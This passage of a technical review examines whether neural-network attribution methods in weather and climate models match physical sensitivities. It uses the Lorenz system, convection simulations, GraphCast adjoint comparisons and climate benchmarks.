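$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

with $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$. The state circles within one of two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and now and then crosses to the other. The system is chaotic, and near the crossing a tiny change can decide which lobe the state enters next.

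Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance in data held out from training. They then computed $\mathbf{M}$ for the same interval from the equations and built three references, each with the formula of an attribution method but with $\mathbf{M}$ in place of the network's gradient:

- The tangent-linear reference is $\mathbf{M}$ itself and matches the gradient.
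- The state-weighted reference multiplies each entry by the value of its input and matches Input×Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
- The path-integrated reference averages $\mathbf{M}$ along the line from a baseline to the state, multiplies by the distance from the baseline, and matches Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

Only the first is an established quantity in weather science. The other two are new.

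The third equation, which gives the rate of change of $z$ as $xy - \frac{8}{3}z$, alone shows how far the references can differ. This example uses the state (6, 9, 24) and the baseline (0, 0, 24), which is close to the system's average state.

| Reference | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear | 9 | 6 | −2.7 |
| State-weighted | 54 | 54 | −64 |
| Path-integrated | 27 | 27 | 0 |

The most important variable is $x$ in the first row and $z$ in the second, while $x$ and $y$ tie in the third. All three rows follow exactly from the same equation, so a method that disagrees with the reference in one row may perfectly match the reference in another.

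### Which methods matched which reference

Higgs and colleagues compared seven methods with the references at 500 states: the gradient, Input×Gradient, three versions of LRP, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values. With three inputs and three outputs, each explanation had nine entries per state. They used four scores:

- Sign agreement is the share of entries with the same sign in the explanation and the reference, leaving out zeros and the smallest quarter of the reference values.
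- Dominant-variable accuracy is how often both give the largest score to the same input. Guessing would give 1/3.
- Mean rank correlation compares the order of the three inputs for each output, ignoring sign.
- Magnitude correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the absolute values of all the entries.

The methods fell into three families, and each family came closest to the reference built for it. How clearly the families separated depended on the score:

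| Score | Method and its own reference | Method and another family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |
| Sign agreement | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |

The first range excludes LRP's α1β0 rule, which passes back only positive contributions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with Input×Gradient scores, compared with 0.95 for the other two LRP rules. Dropping negative contributions can make sense for a classifier if the user wants to see the evidence for a class, but it is a poor choice for most forecasts because weather depends on the balance between opposing effects.

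Sign agreement of about 0.7 should be judged against the 0.5 that random signs would give. Higgs and colleagues explain the high values by the Lorenz equations, which they say fix the signs in $\mathbf{M}$, so that all three references share them. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying by an input's value flips the sign whenever that value is negative. At the mirror-image state (−6, −9, 24), the tangent-linear reference for the rate of $z$ is (−9, −6, −2.7), but the state-weighted one is still (54, 54, −64). Over the two states, the signs match in four of six entries. In the Lorenz system, $x$ and $y$ are negative half the time and $z$ is practically never negative, so weighting by the raw values would preserve about two thirds of the signs. Comparing a method with the wrong reference would therefore be expected to give a sign agreement of roughly 0.67.

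The families also depend on the methods' settings. When Higgs and colleagues replaced hidden features with values from real states near the one they were explaining, the Shapley values formed a pattern much like the gradient's. Using these replacement values changed the question being asked, as did switching between the four baselines for the global temperature estimate.

### Accurate forecasts with wrong sensitivities

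Higgs and colleagues then examined where on the butterfly the explanations were closest to their references. They measured the mismatch at each state as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the mismatch is 0 when two sets of scores are proportional. They also measured how unevenly $\mathbf{M}$ stretches small changes, using the ratio of its strongest stretching to its weakest. This ratio tends to be high in the unstable crossing between the lobes and low inside them.

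For six of the seven methods, the mismatch with the matching reference fell as the ratio rose (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80), while the network's forecast error rose slightly (rank correlation 0.23). The explanations were therefore worst in the calm lobes, where the forecasts tended to be best. Errors hardly grow there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well.

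Part of this pattern may come from the measure, because a high cosine similarity is easier to get when one sensitivity is much larger than the others. Suppose the true sensitivities to two inputs are 10 and 1, and the network's are 11 and 0. The cosine similarity is 0.995. If the true sensitivities are 1 and 1 and the network's are 2 and 0, the errors are the same size, but the cosine similarity is only 0.71. The experiment still shows that a network can forecast almost perfectly in places where its sensitivities are poor, so accuracy can't substitute for checking them. But a rank correlation of 0.23 is too weak to show that better forecasts generally come with worse explanations.

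Redundant inputs make this problem worse. If the true dependence is on thermometer A but a network forecasts from thermometer B, its forecasts will be right every day, but its sensitivities to both thermometers will be wrong. Shan, Steele‐Dunne and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of the Jacobian of a DNN Observation Operator*, found a similar problem in networks that predict a radar signal from soil moisture and leaf area. When the inputs included soil moisture from several layers, or when the simulated training inputs contained errors, the networks still predicted well but their sensitivities were no longer physically plausible. For the same reason, the skill retained by the smaller Seoul pollution network is only limited evidence about physics.

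The strongest evidence comes from a more realistic flow. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated a two-dimensional fluid heated from below and cooled from above, the kind of convection from which Lorenz derived his equations. They trained four differently designed networks on 50 simulations. For 20 further simulations, they calculated how the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead depended on the earlier temperatures and velocities. The reference values came from the adjoint of the same simulation that produced the training data, so a mismatch couldn't be due to differences between two physical models.

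| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of sensitivities | Cosine similarity with the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. The relative error in the table is the size of the difference between the network's sensitivities and the adjoint's, divided by the size of the adjoint's. A map that gave every input a score of zero would have a relative error of 1, so three of the four networks did worse on average than a map of zeros. Their maps still contained some information, since the cosine similarities were positive. The network with the most accurate forecasts also had the best sensitivities, but the second most accurate had sensitivities no better than those of the least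 accurate.

Chen and colleagues also changed the starting states and reran each network. The gradients closely predicted each network's responses, so they passed a perturbation test. They explained the networks faithfully, but the networks had learned the wrong dependencies.

### Weather models and their physical counterparts

Higgs and colleagues describe one encouraging comparison for large weather models. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina and colleagues, 2025) measured how the kinetic energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay during the storm Xynthia depended on the earlier state of the atmosphere. The gradients of an AI model and the adjoint of a physical model both identified the same narrow filament of moist air as the main driver of the storm's growth. Their maps for water vapour, temperature and north–south wind had very similar patterns, although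 the AI model's were smoother.

A match for one storm could be luck. In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report correlations of at least 0.7 between AI and physical sensitivities in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. They don't explain in the presentation how they chose the cases or calculated the correlations. Doyle also co-wrote the Xynthia study, so this result doesn't independently confirm it.

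Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. They first checked their calculation. For any small change $\delta x_0$ and any set of output weights $\lambda$, a correct adjoint must satisfy

$$\langle \mathbf{M}\,\delta x_0,\ \lambda \rangle = \langle \delta x_0,\ \mathbf{M}^{T}\lambda \rangle$$

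where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The two sides agreed to 15 digits, so the gradients were exact.

They then changed the wind at one point in a jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In the physical model MPAS-A, the disturbance moved downstream. In GraphCast, part of it did too, but a strong disturbance also stayed at the original point. Working backwards from the temperature at that point gave similarly odd results:

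- MPAS-A was sensitive to earlier temperatures upstream, in a wave pattern. GraphCast was sensitive to earlier temperature only at the point itself.
- Both models were sensitive to the wind upstream, but GraphCast's pattern was noisier.
- GraphCast's sensitivities to humidity were about ten times as large as those of MPAS-A.

NeuralGCM, which combines conventional equations of motion with neural networks for smaller-scale processes, did show sensitivity upstream, but with noise at various heights. Higgs and colleagues report the same main findings from the 2026 journal version of Tian and colleagues' study.

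GraphCast's gradients exactly described how the model responds to small changes, so the implausible map showed a problem with the model rather than the attribution method. This problem could affect data assimilation, in which forecasters combine observations with a forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Some assimilation systems use an adjoint to calculate how an observation should change that estimate. Tian and colleagues warn that with GraphCast's adjoint, a single observation could lead to noisy corrections unphysically far away.

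However, the MPAS-A adjoint is an imperfect reference. It covers only processes that the model's grid can resolve and leaves out convection and radiation, which GraphCast's gradients include. Humidity affects the weather partly through convection, so the adjoint may understate its importance, which may account for some of the tenfold difference. These omissions do not as easily explain a wind disturbance that stays in place within a jet stream. Chen and colleagues note that comparisons between unlike models can also reflect differences in resolution, variables and starting data.

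Doyle and Lloveras also used GraphCast, and they call its gradients dynamically consistent for forecasts of ten days or more. For Storm Pedro in February 2026, they traced five-day forecast errors over western Europe and the eastern Atlantic back to the starting state. The sensitive regions tilted upstream with height, as they do in adjoints of physical models. Both groups may be right, because Tian and colleagues looked at a single point over six hours, while Doyle and Lloveras averaged errors over a large region and many variables, which could cancel much of the noise. Running both tests on the same cases would show whether this explains the difference.

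Improving a forecast with the gradients is a weaker test of whether they match the physics. Higgs and colleagues cite work by Vonich and Hakim, who used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting state and cut ten-day forecast errors by 86%. This is good evidence that the gradients describe GraphCast, but some of the adjustments may compensate for GraphCast's own errors instead of correcting the starting state. One could check by running a physical model from the adjusted state to see whether its forecast also improves.

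### A synthetic climate benchmark and a ranking of methods

When no adjoint is available, climate scientists can write an equation of their own. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) did this in *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*. As Higgs and colleagues describe it, the benchmark's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_d(x_d)$$

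The contribution of input $i$ is therefore $C_i(x_i)$ by construction. The benchmark confirmed for regression that sensitivities and contributions are distinct quantities.

Like the simulations by Koenen and Wright, the benchmark has no joint effects, so it can't distinguish Integrated Gradients from Shapley values with the same baseline. The Lorenz equations have only three variables, but they are a harder test in this respect because they contain the products $xy$ and $xz$.

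Bommer and colleagues ranked attribution methods without using a reference explanation. Their networks' task was to identify the decade of an annual temperature map from 40 climate-model simulations covering 1920 to 2080. The properties they scored included complexity, which is how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, and randomization, which is the weight-scrambling check.

| Methods | Robustness | Faithfulness | Complexity | Randomization |
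|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, LRP, Input×Gradient | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weaker |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad, FusionGrad | Similar | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger |

NoiseGrad averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the network, and FusionGrad alters both the network and the input. No method came first on every property, and some results also differed between the two types of network. The rows separate contribution from sensitivity, as in the Lorenz experiment. Many perturbation tests give higher scores to contributions than to sensitivities, which may partly explain the second group's lower faithfulness. A climate scientist who wants to know what would happen if a region warmed slightly shouldn't reject the gradient because of this ranking.

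### Robustness in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, a robustness score can reward the wrong answer, because it favours explanations that stay the same when the input changes slightly. Take the rule

$$x_{\text{next}} = 4x(1 - x)$$

which is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Starting at 0.49 or 0.51 leads to the same value after five steps, about 0.10, because the rule gives the same result for $x$ and $1 - x$. But the sensitivity of that value to the starting point is −19 at 0.49 and +19 at 0.51. An exact gradient therefore reverses its sign over a change of 0.02 and gets a terrible robustness score. An explanation that gave both starting points a sensitivity of zero would get a perfect score and be wrong about both.

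The Lorenz network's gradient likewise changes rapidly near the crossing between the lobes, because the true sensitivity does. Higgs and colleagues similarly say that an unstable explanation may be physically realistic when the climate is near a tipping point. If a reference is available, it makes more sense to check whether the explanation changes as much as the reference does. If not, the tester can run the network on inputs close to each of the two being compared and check whether its responses differ in the way the two explanations imply. Instability from random sampling is still a fault.

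### Where the equations run out

The Lorenz system is a best case because its equations are complete and exact. A full weather model only approximates the atmosphere, so when its adjoint disagrees with a network, either could be wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because AI weather models are often trained on records that a physical model partly produced, and the network may have learned that model's errors.

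Correlated inputs also complicate the comparison. Temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another, so changing only the temperature at one grid point can create an input unlike the training data. A physical model can still calculate the result from its equations, but the network has to extrapolate. A mismatch between the two may do little harm to ordinary forecasts but could matter a great deal for data assimilation or a scientific conclusion. Higgs and colleagues suggest perturbing groups of variables that belong together, which they call "super-features". This grouping could also make comparisons with an adjoint more meaningful.

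Many forecasts have no suitable adjoint. Chen and colleagues had none for a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data. They looked instead for three kinds of indirect evidence. The average sensitivities for 11 El Niño events kept their pattern when the team left out any one of the three most extreme events. Larger changes to the inputs moved the forecasts by about as much as the gradients predicted. The patterns also fitted established accounts of how El Niño develops: warming in the eastern Pacific, westerly winds over the tropical Pacific and a cool tropical Atlantic all favour it.

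The first two results show that the explanation is stable and faithful to the network, but not that the network has learned the physics. In the convection experiment, each of the four networks' gradients predicted that network's own responses well, even though three of the networks had sensitivities far from the adjoint. Only the third result bears on the physics, and it has all the weaknesses of a comparison with expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe it as consistency with established dynamics, not as direct validation.
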